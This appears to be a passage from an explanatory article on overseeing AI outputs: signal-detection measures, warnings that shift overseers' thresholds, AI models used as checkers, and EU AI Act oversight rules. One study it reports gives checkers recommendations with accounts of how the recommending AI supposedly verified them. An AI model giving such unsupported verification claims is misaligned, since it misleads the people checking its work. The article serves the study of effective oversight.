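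The threshold formula partly justifies demanding stronger evidence when targets are rare, but not when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour. In such cases, a warning that only makes overseers more willing to reject outputs could be useful, because it would counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback also reduced misses.

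False alarms use up checking time, which matters when bad outputs are rare. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are bad. The overseer skims all of them, flags the suspicious ones, and has time to investigate 50 properly. Assume that an investigation always gives the right answer. The table uses the hit and false-alarm rates from the earlier example, in which only warning A improved judgement.

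| | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Errors found in 50 investigations, picked at random from those flagged | Errors found in 50 investigations, most suspicious first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 12 | 196 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| After warning A | 15 | 196 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| After warning B | 15 | 323 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

After warning B, the overseer flags three more of the bad outputs but finds fewer of them when investigating, because the 50 investigations are spread over a longer list. The overseer would find more by investigating the most suspicious outputs first, and the change in threshold would then hardly matter. A warning can help an overseer who works this way only if it improves the order of the list, which requires better judgement.

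With unlimited time, an overseer would find about three more errors after warning B than before it, but would have to investigate 130 more outputs. At five minutes each, that is nearly four hours of work for each extra error, which would be worthwhile when checking drug dosages but not restaurant recommendations.

### AI models as checkers

Another AI system can do the checking to save people time. An automated checker doesn't get bored, but it can still lean towards one answer. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues compared 19 AI models with 1,667 adults on the portrait test described earlier, using the same pictures and practice examples. People were nearly neutral at every age, with a c close to 0, while the models' c values ranged from −1.10 to 1.45.

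The best models could tell AI portraits from real photographs better than people in their twenties, whose average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 2.33. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41 but was biased towards answering "AI" (c = −0.97). It caught all 132 AI-generated portraits and also called 22.7 per cent of the real photographs AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13 and was biased towards answering "real" (c = 0.44). It missed about 13 per cent of the AI portraits but seems to have called only one of the 66 real photographs AI.

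The test contained two AI portraits for every real photograph, so its results are a poor guide to how useful the models would be when fakes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 portraits were AI-generated and the models performed at the same rates, Claude Fable 5 would catch all 20 but also flag about 223 real photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol would catch about 17 and wrongly flag about 15. The estimate of 15 is uncertain because it depends on a single photograph, but GPT-5.6 Sol would clearly leave far less work for whoever checked its results, even though Claude Fable 5 had the higher d′.

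In principle, a bias toward one answer should be easier to correct than a lack of skill. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Fable 5's confidence was on average 9.3 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A user could therefore act only on its most confident "AI" answers, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

Telling a model how rare fakes are may make it overcorrect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked language models whether German texts had been written by a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts were AI-written. Most of the models trained to act as assistants changed their answers more than this information justified.

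A checker may be too suspicious of one kind of material and too trusting of another. In the portrait test, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68 per cent of the real photographs as AI-generated. In a pilot test by Laubrock, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14 per cent of the chat messages it had written. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is a reason to measure a checker's false alarms and misses on the material it will check.

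The models' explanations would not help a human overseer much either. The models often justified an "AI" answer by pointing to overly smooth skin. Those that gave this reason were 24 percentage points more accurate than average on AI-generated portraits but 78 points less accurate on real photographs, so the reason mostly indicated which answer the model had given, not whether it was right.

Extra information can make an AI checker more suspicious, just as a warning can make a person more suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Half the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements, and the reviews always contained the evidence. Some recommendations came with an account of how the recommending AI had supposedly verified them.

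The checkers caught nearly every error with or without a confident account, but they rejected more good recommendations when they had one. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the average share of good recommendations rejected (the false-alarm rate) rose from 39 per cent with no account to 60 per cent with a detailed one, while sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The most affected model's false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 98 per cent, while two Claude models changed much less.

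Much of the problem was that the checkers could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Naming the restaurant reduced the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds, though three of the five models still became more likely to flag outputs as the account grew longer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. With 20 bad outputs in 1,000, using it would mean sending back more than 200 additional good outputs and catching at most one more error.

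### How checking AI differs from spotting deepfakes

Overseers have several advantages over people who come across a possible deepfake online. The first is that an overseer may see thousands of outputs from one system and can learn its patterns, while somebody scrolling through a feed sees pictures from many unknown people and generators. The students in Vicente and Matute's experiment estimated the AI's error rate fairly well after 60 samples.

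An overseer may also find out later whether a decision was right, for example when a biopsy confirms or contradicts a scan. This can improve judgement in a way that a warning can't, but only if the results reach the person who made the decision, and many don't. If a bank rejects a sound loan application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so an overseer who rejects too many applications may never find out.

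A viewer who doubts a video can often do little more than look again, but an overseer may have the tools to open the original document, repeat a calculation or order another test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective oversight, adds that a poor interface or too little time can keep overseers from noticing such evidence and using it.

Finally, overseers have to decide, because putting off every doubtful case creates a queue. A person who is unsure about a video can just not share it. Having to decide makes false alarms more visible, since somebody must deal with each rejected output, and gives organisations a reason to count them.

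Because of these advantages, oversight can improve without changing how suspicious anybody is. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI should judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Across their ten datasets, this would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. A second person would have been needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

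The method depends on the people being good at the task. The AI in those data was right 77 per cent of the time, which left plenty of room for human judgement to improve the results. In the example with 1,000 outputs and 20 errors, Berger and colleagues' formula implies that two people who are each right 90 per cent of the time would reduce the errors to about 14. If each were right only 80 per cent of the time, there would be about 46 errors, more than if nobody had checked.

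### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their outputs and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

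These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 mentions the danger of trusting an AI system too much but not the danger of trusting it too little. A company could respond by warning overseers that the AI makes mistakes, which might only make them reject more good outputs. That would hardly meet the standard proposed by the EU's data protection supervisor, which describes effective oversight as human involvement that improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable (EDPS, 2025).

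Courts have also been unwilling to accept possible AI error as an excuse. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented, on the grounds that checking them was the lawyers' job.

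Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which are expensive because people oversee AI in many different settings. A checklist can confirm that overseers have read a warning about automation bias. To find out whether the warning helped, an organisation would have to mix outputs it knows to be good or bad into the overseers' normal work, at a realistic rate, and count both the errors they miss and the good outputs they reject.
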